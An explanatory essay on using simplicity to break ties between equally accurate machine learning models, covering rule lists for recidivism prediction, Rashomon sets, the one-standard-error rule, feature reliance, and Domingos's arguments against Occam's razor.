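# Simplicity as a tie-breaker between equally accurate models, and its failure when experts reject the features the simple model uses

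## What does it mean to break a tie by simplicity?

In machine learning, a computer builds a prediction program, called a model, from examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. A project usually produces several candidate models, built with different methods or settings, and someone has to pick one. The usual first criterion is how well each model predicts new cases. When several predict about equally well, many practitioners break the tie by choosing the simplest. This habit is called Occam's razor, after the fourteenth-century philosopher William of Ockham, although modern versions have only a tenuous connection with him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity*.

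Criminal justice supplies a good example. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, took the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, and predicted who would face a new criminal charge within two years. One of their models is a list of three rules. The user starts at the top and stops at the first rule that fits:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
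2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.

The list predicts no new charge for everyone else. Lists like this one (some had a fourth rule) were right 66.5% of the time on people whose records were not used to build them. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that draws on more than 130 questions, was right 66.0% of the time. The researchers also tried a random forest, an ensemble method that builds many decision trees on varied samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy among the lists, the forest and seven other learning methods. Accuracy varied far more between slices of the data than between methods.

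Unlike the forest, the list is simple enough for anyone to memorise, so we would choose it if we broke the tie by simplicity. But its first rule treats young men differently from young women, and some lawyers and criminologists would refuse to use it for that reason alone.

### Data, error and overfitting

A feature is one input to a model, such as age or the number of prior offences. Pedro Domingos's *A Few Useful Things to Know about Machine Learning* uses the example of a spam filter, where each feature records whether a particular word appears in the email. The learning method builds the model from training data, which are examples that each include the features and the right answer. A high score on these examples proves little, because a program that memorised every email would score perfectly and be useless on the next one. The important measure is generalisation error, the model's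 error on new cases from the same source.

Nobody can observe generalisation error directly, so builders estimate it on examples they have held back. They compare candidate models on validation data, and a model's performance there is its validation score. They keep separate test data for a final check on the chosen model, because the best of many candidates on any one set of data does best partly by luck. When data are scarce, builders often use cross-validation. They split the examples into, for instance, ten parts, train on nine and score on the tenth, repeat this until they have scored on every part, and average the results. Angelino and colleagues got their 66.5% this way. They call it test accuracy, but it serves as a validation score once someone uses it to choose between models.

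A model overfits when it learns accidents of the training data along with the real pattern. In Domingos's example, a learner produces a model that is 100% accurate on the training data but 50% accurate on new data, when it could have produced one that was 75% accurate on both. Simplicity is relevant to overfitting because a model with more adjustable parts can generally fit more of these accidents.

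Two models are tied when the difference between their validation scores is too small to distinguish from chance, or too small to matter for the intended use. Checking the first condition requires a statistical test.

### What counts as simple

A simpler model here means one that is smaller by some stated measure. The crudest measure is the number of features the model uses. For rule lists, one can count the rules, and for decision trees, the leaves, which are the end points where the tree gives its answer. For equations, one usually counts the parameters, which are the numbers that the learning method adjusts to fit the data. A straight line, y = a + bx, has two parameters, and a parabola has three.

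Description length, the number of bits needed to write the model down in a chosen code, is more general. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) includes two easy cases. If the candidates form a finite set and all get codes of equal length, each needs a number of bits equal to the base-2 logarithm of the size of the set, so picking one model out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. If a model consists of parameters stored at b bits each, its length is proportional to b times the number of parameters. At most 2^k models can have a length of k bits or less, so there are few short models, and when one fits the data, its fit is harder to attribute to luck.

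Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, add the number of bits needed to describe the model to the number needed to encode the right answers given the model's predictions. An answer to which the model assigned probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so it takes one bit if the probability was 50% and about 0.15 bits if it was 90%. When two models predict the same data equally well by this measure, the answers take the same number of bits for both, so the shorter model has the lower total and wins the tie.

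These measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders. An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time ("is the brightness above 5?"). In *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg built oblique trees, which can test a weighted sum of all the features at once. They used them to tell stars from galaxies in 2,462 images, each with 14 measurements. The oblique trees averaged 4.3 leaves and 98.9% accuracy. C4.5, a standard method that tests single features, averaged 98.5% accuracy but needed 14.3 leaves, more than three times as many.

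The oblique tree has fewer leaves than the ordinary tree, but it can take more entries to write down. A tree that splits in two at each test has one test fewer than it has leaves, so the ordinary tree has about 13 tests. Each consists of a feature and a threshold, which makes roughly 27 entries in all. The oblique tree has about three tests, but each can have 14 weights and a threshold, for as many as 50 entries. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that by "smaller" they mean fewer leaves, and that an oblique tree can hold more information than the ordinary tree it replaces.

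Domingos gives a more extreme example, the function sign(sin(ax)). It has only one parameter, fewer than a straight line, yet with a suitable value of a it can separate an arbitrarily large set of points on a line, however they are labelled. The complexity is in the digits of a, which needs at least n bits to pick out one of the 2^n possible labellings of n points. When n is large, the model therefore has a large description length despite having only one parameter.

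How simple a model is depends as much on how the inputs are coded as on the measure of simplicity. Suppose a lender's table has two columns, income and debts. Model A approves applicants whose income exceeds their debts, and Model B approves applicants whose income exceeds 30,000. As an ordinary decision tree, B needs one test and two leaves. A needs many tests, because its boundary runs diagonally between the two columns and each test can only split one column at a fixed value. If the lender replaces the income column with a balance column, income minus debts, A needs only one test (is the balance above zero?) and B needs many, although each model still approves the same applicants as before.

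Webb makes the same complaint in *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, using two rules. One covers ages 20 to 40, and the other covers ages 20 to 30 or 30 to 40. The second is longer, but they mean the same thing, so they cannot differ in accuracy.

Information theory limits how much a model's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. *Grounding Occam's Razor in a Formal Theory of Simplicity* (2020) discusses a theorem that applies if models are computer programs. For any two programming languages, there is a constant C such that a model's lengths in the two languages differ by at most C. The constant hardly matters for very long programs, but it may be much larger than the difference between a three-rule list and a five-rule list, so someone still has to choose the language. In practice, subject experts often make that choice unknowingly when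 they decide which columns the data table should have.

### How much a model relies on a feature

Before an expert can object to a feature, someone has to find out whether the model uses it. Reading the model is enough for a three-rule list but not for a random forest, where the common method is to scramble the feature's values and measure how much the model's score changes.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a feature as its error after that feature's values are shuffled, divided by its error before. For example, a model might be right on 90% of the validation cases. We shuffle the age column of the validation table, so that each person gets somebody else's age, and leave the model and the other columns unchanged. The column still contains the same ages, but they no longer have anything to do with the outcomes.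 If the model is now right on 78% of the cases, its error has risen from 10% to 22%, so the ratio is 2.2. One can also report the difference, 12 percentage points. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature at all. Because each shuffle is random, analysts repeat it and average the results.

Both the error ratio and the drop in accuracy are worth checking. If a model's error rises from 1% to 3%, the ratio is 3, but accuracy falls by only two percentage points.

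Shuffling can mislead when features are correlated. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) considers a model that uses two closely correlated features. Shuffling one also breaks its link with the other, so the model receives combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of employment. Its error can rise even when the unshuffled feature still carries nearly all the information.

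Even when one model relies on a feature, another model with the same accuracy may not need it. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and prior offences, they got a list of two rules: predict a new charge for anyone with more than three priors, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS. In Broward County, then, leaving out sex loses almost no accuracy and makes the model even shorter, but this may not be true elsewhere.

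### Four objections an expert can raise

A rejected feature is an input, or a direction of effect, that subject experts say a sound model should not use. Experts can mean quite different things when they reject a model, and the remedies differ too.

Experts who reject a feature may mean that it should not be in the model. Marty and colleagues describe a well-known image task of sorting birds into water birds and land birds. Water birds mostly appear in front of water, so a classifier can do well by using the background, but it will then fail on a duck in a field. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the outcome in the available data through a relationship that may not hold elsewhere.

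A feature may also belong in the model but have an effect in the wrong direction, as when extra convictions lower the predicted risk. Shuffling detects this fault poorly because it measures how much the predictions depend on a feature, not the direction of the effect. To see the direction, one has to raise the input and watch how the prediction changes. A builder can prevent the fault with a monotonicity constraint, which allows the prediction only to rise, or only to fall, as the input increases.

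A third complaint is that the three-rule list ignores the person's current charge, which a judge might consider reason enough to reject it. Preferring models with few features invites this objection. Shuffling doesn't help here either, because a feature that the model leaves out has a ratio of exactly 1, whether it is irrelevant or vital.

Lastly, using the feature may be illegal or unethical. Race and sex are obvious examples, but Angelino and colleagues also list questions from a sample COMPAS survey about how often a person has barely enough money to get by and whether the person's mother was ever arrested. An expert can object on these grounds while accepting that the answers are predictive. More data will not settle this objection, whereas better data could support or undermine the first three, which are at least partly claims about how the world works.

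Deleting the column may not solve the problem either. None of the optimal lists uses race, yet they wrongly predict a new charge more often for Black people than for white people, much as COMPAS does. Angelino and colleagues suggest that the remaining features explain this difference, since Black people in the data tended to be younger and had longer criminal records, averaging 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white people.

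### Two reasons to prefer the simple model

People may prefer the simpler model because they expect it to predict better or because they can understand it. Domingos treats these reasons as two separate versions of Occam's razor. He accepts simplicity as a virtue in its own right but denies that it leads to accuracy. Philosophers similarly distinguish believing the simpler theory from adopting it as a working tool, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two need different justifications.

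When two models have equal validation scores, choosing the simpler one can improve prediction only if the scores missed a difference between them. Simplicity is supposed to protect against overfitting, but a forest that had overfitted badly would already have a worse validation score than the list. The scores may still miss a difference because of noise or because of distribution shift, where the data the model is used on differ from the data used to build and validate it.

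When two models are equally accurate, ease of understanding is still a reason to prefer one of them, but small size is only a proxy for it. A tree with only four leaves is hard to read if it has 14 weights at every test. Angelino and colleagues make a similar point about a rival model that used the same two features as their shortest list and was about as accurate, but was a regression equation that takes a calculator to apply. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether choosing by something as vague as simplicity promotes good decisions at all.

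An expert's objection also carries different weight depending on the reason for preferring simplicity. If the point is better prediction, an expert who calls a feature spurious is offering evidence about how the model will do on new cases, and somebody has to weigh it against the evidence from simplicity. If the point is understanding, the simple model was partly meant to make such objections possible. The expert could see that the list uses sex because the list is three lines long. The forest had the same column available, but reading the forest doesn't show how much it relies on that column.

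## When are two models tied, and how common are ties?

A validation score comes from a limited number of cases, so it depends partly on luck. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's measured accuracy and the accuracy it would have on unlimited new cases. For a model with accuracy p on n cases, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that gets 900 out of 1,000 cases right has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. Its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 88% to 92%, about two standard errors either way.

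Suppose that Model A gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and a simpler Model B gets 890 of the same cases right. McNemar's test checks whether A is really better by using only the cases that one model got right and the other got wrong, since the rest favour neither. There might be 40 cases that only A got right and 30 that only B got right. If the models were equally good, each of these 70 cases would be like the toss of a fair coin. Seventy tosses split 40 to 30, or more unevenly, about 28% of the time, so the one-percentage-point gap is weak evidence that A is better. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant only if chance would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

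If instead only A is right on 10 cases and only B is right on 1, the gap shrinks to 0.9 points, but 11 coin tosses split this unevenly only about 1% of the time. The smaller gap is stronger evidence of a difference in accuracy, because the two models agree on nearly all the other cases.

### No difference found, or no difference that matters?

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that the models are equally good. In the 40–30 example, the data are compatible with A being between 0.6 points worse and 2.6 points better. If a hospital plans to screen a million people, a difference of two points would mean 20,000 more wrong answers, so it would be rash to call this a tie. More data might settle the question. With 10,000 cases and the same proportions, only A would be right on 400 and only B on 300, and chance alone would hardly ever produce that split.

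With enough data, almost any difference in accuracy becomes statistically significant. If, out of a million cases, only A is right on 35,500 and only B is right on 34,500, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but A is only 0.1 percentage points more accurate. Many users would give that up for a model they could read, though whether a difference matters depends on what the model is for.

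### The one-standard-error rule

Builders often have to choose from a series of models of increasing complexity, such as trees with more and more leaves. A popular shortcut is the one-standard-error rule, which picks the simplest model whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the lowest. For example, a tree with 20 leaves might have the lowest error, 10%, with a standard error of 0.95 points, so the cut-off is 10.95%. If trees with eight, four and two leaves have errors of 10.4%, 10.8% and 13%, the rule picks the tree with four leaves.

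Leo Breiman and colleagues introduced the rule in 1984 for decision trees. They reported that it made the trees more stable, according to *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022). *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) presents it as a way to apply Occam's razor. *A Survey of Tuning Parameter Selection for High-dimensional Regression* (2019) gives two reasons for the rule. Cross-validation errors are only estimates, so the model with the lowest error may not be the best, and the rule assumes that simpler models are preferable.

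The one-standard-error margin is a convention. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) points out that a one-sided test at the 5% level would correspond to about 1.6 standard errors, and that this threshold is also a convention.

More seriously, the rule uses the standard error of a single model's score and doesn't account for both models being tested on the same cases. It disagrees with the paired test in both examples above. When the split is 40 to 30, the gap of 1 point exceeds the 0.95-point margin, so the rule keeps the complex model, although the test found no significant difference. When the split is 10 to 1, the gap of 0.9 points is within the margin, so the rule picks the simple model, although the test found a significant difference.

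*Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026) shows the effect of this flaw in a program that determines the number of resonances, or peaks, in nuclear reaction data. The original rule found far too few. A modified rule that accounts for the correlation between the models came close to the true number, especially at lower energies.

The rule can also make models much simpler. In a simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), it chose models half the size of those with the lowest error. In another, it had about the same effect as training on only 23% of the data. According to the paper, little is known about the models the rule selects, except that they are smaller.

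### Counting the near-ties

In 2001, Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many different models with about the same error. It comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting but plausible accounts of the same crime. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, defines the Rashomon set as

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Here F is a class of models, such as all decision trees with up to five leaves. L(f) is the loss of model f on the data (for instance, its error rate), L* is the lowest loss of any model in the class, and ε is the tolerance. If the best tree has an error of 10% and the tolerance is one percentage point, the set contains every tree with an error of 11% or less. The Rashomon ratio is the size of the set divided by the size of the class.

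A model can be in the Rashomon set without being tied with the best one under the paired test, because researchers choose the tolerance themselves and usually measure the loss on training data.

Counting the models in the set is hard because model classes are huge. With only ten yes-or-no features, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ decision trees with at most four splits on any path. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents the first program that lists the whole set for small trees. The program builds trees piece by piece. If an unfinished tree would miss the cut-off even if all its unfinished branches predicted perfectly, the program discards it and every tree that could grow from it.

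Xin and colleagues ran the program on the Broward County records, which researchers call the COMPAS dataset. Their loss is the error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, typically one percentage point, and their tolerance is a percentage of the lowest loss. With a tolerance of 10%, there were about 265,000 trees, judging from their timing figures. A random forest given the same three seconds found only about 200 of them, so a builder who tries a few standard methods will see very few of the alternatives. With a tolerance of 15% and half the leaf penalty, there were about a trillion trees.

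Parikh writes that more than 1,000 trees come within 1% of the optimum on these data. *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) reports 1,365, but within 5%. The best small trees are wrong about a third of the time, so a 5% tolerance allows nearly two percentage points of extra loss. Even if all 6,907 people were test cases, the standard error would be only about 0.6 points, so some of the 1,365 trees may be measurably worse than the best one. Some may also apply the same tests in a different order and make identical predictions. However, the leaf penalty excludes larger trees that are just as accurate.

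Some datasets have few good trees. Xin and colleagues found only one for a dataset of votes in the US Congress, even with a tolerance of 15%. This may be partly because a percentage tolerance is stricter when the lowest loss is small.

Still, near-ties seem to be common in tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) examined 52 public datasets using trees of increasing depth and polynomials of increasing degree. In all 52, the lowest error fell at first and then levelled off as the models became more complex. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) adds that methods so rarely differ on tabular data that researchers have had to assemble "hard" datasets on which they do.

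### Three sources of ties

Parikh sorts the causes of ties into three groups. Statistical ties come from too few cases or too much noise. A straight line and a gentle curve may fit 50 scattered points equally well, but 50,000 points would probably show which is closer to the truth.

Structural ties remain no matter how much data of the same kind we collect. One cause is missing information. Suppose that X and Z are correlated, but the correlation disappears once we take Y into account. X may affect Y, which affects Z, or Y may affect both X and Z. These two explanations fit the observations equally well, but changing X would affect Z only under the first. To choose between them, we need an experiment, a new measurement or an extra assumption. Structural ties can also occur because the loss has several equally low points, as it often does for neural networks.

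Procedural ties come from how the model is built. Training a neural network from different random starting points can produce different models with similar scores. Restricting the search to small models can also produce ties, because if the best model exceeds the size limit, many small ones may approximate it about equally well.

The three causes can operate together, and a builder can't tell from a tied score which one is responsible. The cause matters because more cases will often break a statistical tie and make a tie-breaking rule unnecessary, but they can't separate two models that would score the same on unlimited data.

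### Why noise lets simple models compete

Noise here means randomness in the outcome that the features cannot predict, such as whether a person released from prison happens to find a job. It creates near-ties by shrinking the gap between models' error rates and making each error rate harder to estimate precisely. Suppose two models have error rates of 10% and 11%, and each recorded outcome then has a 20% chance of flipping. A prediction is now wrong if it was wrong and the outcome did not flip, or if it was right and the outcome flipped. The first model's error rate becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26%, and the second's becomes 26.6%. The gap shrinks from 1 point to 0.6, while the standard error of the first model's error rate, measured on 1,000 cases, grows from 0.95 points to 1.39.

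Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, develop this into a four-step argument:

1. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from case to case.
2. This variation makes performance on the training data a worse guide to performance on new data.
3. Analysts see in cross-validation that their complex models overfit, so they switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
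4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is nearly as good as the best one, so the Rashomon ratio is higher.

They prove the first step for several kinds of noise. For the second, they derive a limit on the gap between training error and true error, and this limit rises with the variance of the loss. They illustrate the third by adding noise to four real datasets, where cross-validation then chose shallower trees. They prove the fourth for decision trees under certain assumptions, such as that every leaf of every good tree is right clearly more often than wrong. In their experiments, the ratio fell steadily as trees became deeper or linear models used more features.

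A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean more good models, since a simpler class contains fewer models. But when the researchers kept the class fixed and flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like these.

The argument still needs a reason to expect a simple model among the many good ones, and the 2019 paper by Semenova and colleagues provides it. If every complex model has a simple one close to it in the space of models, a large enough region of good models must contain some simple ones. This requires the simple class to approximate the complex class well, and the loss to be smooth, so that models close together have similar losses.

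Their numerical example shows how few simple models might be enough to include a good one. Suppose that 1% of a class of 100,000 models are good. If we pick 526 models at random and call them the simple class, the chance that it includes at least one good model is over 99%. The researchers acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. Nor can anyone check the key assumption, that at least one simple model is truly good on new cases, because it concerns data nobody has seen. The argument therefore gives us a reason to look for a simple model that ties with the complex ones, but not to expect the simplest of the tied models to be the most accurate.

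Breiman thought accuracy generally required complexity, and he called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that he was wrong about noisy problems. When she tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from messy maintenance records, complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a simple method that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Computer vision is different because its labels, such as whether a photo contains a chair, are nearly free of noise. She writes that large neural networks dominate vision and language but have made little difference to noisy problems.

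Rudin's claim depends on what counts as simple. She counts any model that fits on a sheet of paper as simple, and recommends modern methods that search hard for the best small model. She thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he had in mind linear models and the decision trees that 1984 software could find, which are often too crude.

How noisy a problem is also depends on what the table records. Loan defaults may look random if the table contains only credit histories, but less random if it also shows who will lose their job next month. Adding a column can therefore reduce the noise and break a tie. Ties can also occur when noise is low. Almost any method does well on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, because the digits look so different from one another. Differently trained neural networks can also be equally accurate on images, although a model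 small enough to write on an index card is unlikely to match them.

### Tied models can rely on different features

Rudin and colleagues give an example from credit scoring. The company FICO released a dataset with 23 features of people's credit histories, and the task is to predict who will default on a loan. The table shows how much each of four models relies on three of the features. A reliance of 1.18 means that shuffling the feature increases the model's loss by 18%.

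| Model | Accuracy | External risk score | Credit inquiries in last six months | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The accuracies varied by about two points between slices of the data, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one model over another. But the share of the credit limit in use is the most important of the three features for logistic regression and irrelevant to the additive model. An expert who objected to that feature would therefore reject the logistic regression but not the additive model. The exact ratios may be unreliable, because credit features tend to be correlated and shuffling correlated features can give misleading results. A single tree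 with seven leaves was also about 72% accurate, so the near-ties included a simple model.

Other features are hard to do without. All 1,365 trees that Wang and colleagues examined use prior offences, though 33 use neither age nor sex. Xin and colleagues measured the lowest and highest reliance on each feature across all the good trees for a dataset. When the task was to predict who would accept a coupon for a bar, every good tree relied heavily on how often the person went to bars. If experts reject a feature like that, they reject every near-tied tree.

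In biology, the features are often the main result, because researchers treat the genes a model relies on as candidates for further study. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regression models to tell tumours from normal tissue, varying the data split and the strength of the penalty on large weights. Average accuracy was around 98% and differed by only 0.21 points between the models with strong and weak penalties. Yet the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important in 73 of 100 splits when the penalty was strong, and in none when it was weak. The gene CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits when the penalty was strong, and in 87 when it was weak.

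This matters for tie-breaking because the one-standard-error rule treats the model with the strongest penalty as the simplest. A biologist who used the rule here would be more likely to report HMGCS2 and less likely to report CCK, for reasons unrelated to cancer. Averaging over many models doesn't solve the problem either. When Bensmail rebuilt a published method for finding marker genes and reran it on 20 resamples of its patients, the averaged list had 50 genes. No model's list contained more than 23 of them, and no gene was on all 20 lists.

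Automated packages, which build and compare many models with little human input, also produce such disagreements. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) ran two of them, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. For each dataset, they found the feature that was among the most important in the largest share of near-tied models, and measured disagreement as the share of models in which it was not. A score of 0.6 means that no feature was among the most important in more than 40% of the models. Disagreement was considerably higher among H2O's near-tied models than among AutoGluon's, which makes it easier for an analyst to pick a model that supports the conclusion they prefer. The comparison is not entirely fair to H2O, because memory problems forced the researchers to limit it to 20 models. They also measured importance differently for its neural networks than for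 its other models, which could account for some of the disagreement.

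## What did Domingos argue against Occam's razor?

Pedro Domingos criticized Occam's razor in *Occam's Two Razors*, a paper he presented at a data-mining conference in New York in 1998. He published a longer version the next year as *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery*. According to Abbott Analytics' *In Praise of Simpler Models* (2006), the talk caused an uproar, with people in the audience yelling.

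Domingos argued that people were using one name for two different rules:

- The first razor applies to two models with the same generalisation error. One should prefer the simpler because simplicity is desirable in itself.
- The second razor applies to two models with the same training error. One should prefer the simpler because it is likely to have lower generalisation error.

Machine Learning Mastery, a tutorial site, quotes his verdict that the first is "largely uncontroversial", while the second, "taken literally, is false".

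The first razor applies when two models will do equally well on new cases. Domingos accepts it, but only as a preference for models that people can understand, so it gives no reason to choose a small model that is hard to follow.

Under the second razor, a builder who knows only how well the models fit the training data uses their sizes to guess which will do better on new cases. Domingos thought this guess was usually wrong in the areas where people mine data, a claim that depends on experiments. He also thought nobody had given a sound theoretical argument for guessing this way, and he answered the three main attempts.

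### The argument from learning theory

Learning theory studies when a good fit to training data carries over to new cases. In 1987, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth used it to defend simplicity in a paper called *Occam's Razor*. They worked in the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) framework, which looks for guarantees that a model is very likely to be nearly right. The basic argument goes as follows:

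1. Before seeing the data, fix a finite set H of candidate models. Write |H| for the number of models in it.
2. Consider a bad model, one whose true error is above ε. It gets a random case right with a probability below 1 − ε, so it gets all m training cases right with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
3. There are at most |H| bad models in the set, so the probability that any of them fits all the training cases is below |H| × e^(−εm).
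4. Set this equal to a small number δ and solve for ε.

With a probability of at least 1 − δ, then, every model in H that fits all m training cases has

error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

A set of models with 20-bit codes contains at most 2²⁰ models, or about a million. With 1,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, the bound is (ln(2²⁰) + ln(20))/1,000 = (13.9 + 3.0)/1,000, or about 1.7%. With 200-bit codes, there are up to 2²⁰⁰ models and the bound is 14.2%. So if a 20-bit model and a 200-bit model both fit the training data perfectly, the shorter one has a much better guarantee, which looks very much like the second razor.

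Domingos replied that the proof uses only the number of models and the fact that the set was fixed in advance, not the length of the models. Suppose we generate 2²⁰ decision trees at random, each with a million leaves, and save the list before looking at any data. The bound for this list is also 1.7%. Judea Pearl had made the same point in 1978. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, quotes him as calling the role of simplicity "only incidental to the analysis".

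Cosma Shalizi gives a neater example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*. He numbers all computer programs in order and, with n training cases, allows only those whose number is a prime no greater than n. As n grows, most of the allowed programs have very large numbers, so they must be long and complicated. But there are only about n/ln(n) of them, so the bound still falls towards zero. A random set with the same number of programs would give the same bound.

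One of our million-leaf trees is very unlikely to fit all 1,000 cases, but a list of a million short rules may not contain a perfect fit either. Whether it does depends on the problem. In Domingos's reading, the theorem covers only the case in which we fixed a small set beforehand and one of its members happened to fit, and it doesn't help us choose the set.

Still, short models have a practical advantage. If we chose the code beforehand, anyone can verify afterwards that a 20-bit model belongs to a set of about a million. A long model gets the same bound only if somebody put it on a short list in advance, which people rarely do. This may be why Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), thinks the theorem comes surprisingly close to a mathematical justification of the razor.

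Even so, a bound is only an upper limit on a model's error. The 200-bit model's limit is 14.2%, but its true error could be 0.5%, while the 20-bit model's could be 1.5%. The second razor is about which model probably has the lower error, and comparing the two limits doesn't settle that. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) likewise accepts the theorem but denies that it favours simple models over complex ones that fit equally well. It adds that Blumer and colleagues probably never meant to prove the razor, since they were mainly interested in which models a computer can learn efficiently.

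### The Bayesian argument

In Bayesian statistics, a model's prior probability expresses how plausible the model is before the data arrive. Its posterior probability, after the data, is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data under the model. Many Bayesians hold that this calculation automatically favours simple models. A flexible class of models can fit many different datasets, so it spreads its probability thinly over them and assigns only a small share to the dataset that actually occurs.

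Suppose a simple class contains 10 models and a complex class contains 1,000. One model in each class fits the data perfectly, and the data rule out the others. If we give each class a prior of one half and divide it equally among its members, the simple model that fits has a prior of 1/20 and the complex one has a prior of 1/2,000. After we see the data, the simple model is still 100 times as probable as the complex one.

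Now suppose we divide the prior equally among all 1,010 models instead. The two surviving models are then equally probable. The data were the same both times, so the preference for the simple model came entirely from giving the two classes equal priors. In earlier work on combining models, Domingos (1997) had pointed out that in Bayesian learning, knowledge or assumptions about the subject go into the prior. A preference for simplicity in the prior is one more assumption about the subject. Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, considers the argument circular for this reason.

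The assumption of equal priors may still be reasonable. An economist who thinks a relationship is as likely to be a straight line as some kind of curve has good grounds for giving the two classes equal priors, and should then prefer the line when both fit. But those grounds depend on the economist's beliefs about that relationship, so they don't apply to other problems.

Kelly instead justifies the razor by arguing that someone who always prefers the simplest theory that fits will change their mind as few times as possible before reaching the truth. This doesn't imply that the simple theory will make fewer errors in the meantime, so it is little help to a hospital that has to choose a model today, though it might appeal to a scientist with years of data to come.

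### The argument from description length

The minimum description length (MDL) principle chooses the model that takes the fewest total bits to encode the model and the data together. Giving a model a code of L bits has the same effect as giving it a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L), so if two models fit the data equally well and one has a code 10 bits shorter, that model is 1,024 times as probable. Domingos's objection to the Bayesian argument therefore applies here too, because we can give the shortest code to any model we like. If we expected a particular tree with a million nodes to be right, we could make its code the shortest by giving it the single bit 1 and starting every other code with 0.

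Peter Grünwald replies to Domingos and Webb in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*. He also answers the common objection that the razor is false because the world is complicated. He says that MDL is a strategy for learning from limited data, and that it will select more complex models as the data grow. For example, a polynomial with ten coefficients can always pass through ten points (provided no two lie on the same vertical line), so its perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict an eleventh. A parabola that passes close to all ten will probably predict the eleventh well too, because parabolas can match so few of the patterns that ten points could form.

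This is a good reason to be suspicious of the ten-coefficient polynomial, but like the learning-theory bound, it is about the size of the class we searched. It gives us no reason to prefer the parabola to a complicated curve from an equally restricted class.

### Counting the models tried

Domingos argued that overfitting comes from the number of models a learning method tries before selecting one, not from the complexity of the model.

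Yaser Abu-Mostafa uses an old swindle to make a similar point in his lecture slides. Someone receives a letter each week for five weeks predicting the result of a football game, and every prediction is right. The sixth prediction costs $50. The recipient doesn't know that the sender wrote to 32 people and sent each a different one of the 32 possible sequences, so one of them was bound to get a perfect record. The winning sequence is no more complicated than what a real expert would have sent, and it is worthless only because the sender also sent the other 31.

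Complex models often come from large searches because there are more of them to try, so complexity and overfitting tend to go together. But a simple model can also come from a large search. Suppose a program searches a million short rules and keeps the best, while an engineer writes down one elaborate model from a physics textbook and tests it once. The short rule's fit is more likely to be due to luck.

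Domingos tried to turn this idea into a method. In *Process-oriented evaluation*, Domingos (1999) divides existing defences against overfitting into those that hold back data for validation and those that penalise complexity, and argues that neither is adequate unless one also considers the search that produced the model. His own method estimates a model's error from the steps that led to it. In *A Process-Oriented Heuristic for Model Selection*, Domingos (1998) built it into CN2, a program that learns rules. The new version was more accurate than the standard one on a large majority of datasets and also produced simpler models, so giving up the second razor need not lead to bigger models.

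In *Beyond Occam's Razor*, Domingos accepts an odd consequence of the method, which is that the same model can have two different expected errors, depending on how somebody found it. The model makes the same predictions either way, but its expected error describes what we should believe about it, and a perfect record is weaker evidence when we know about the 31 other letters.

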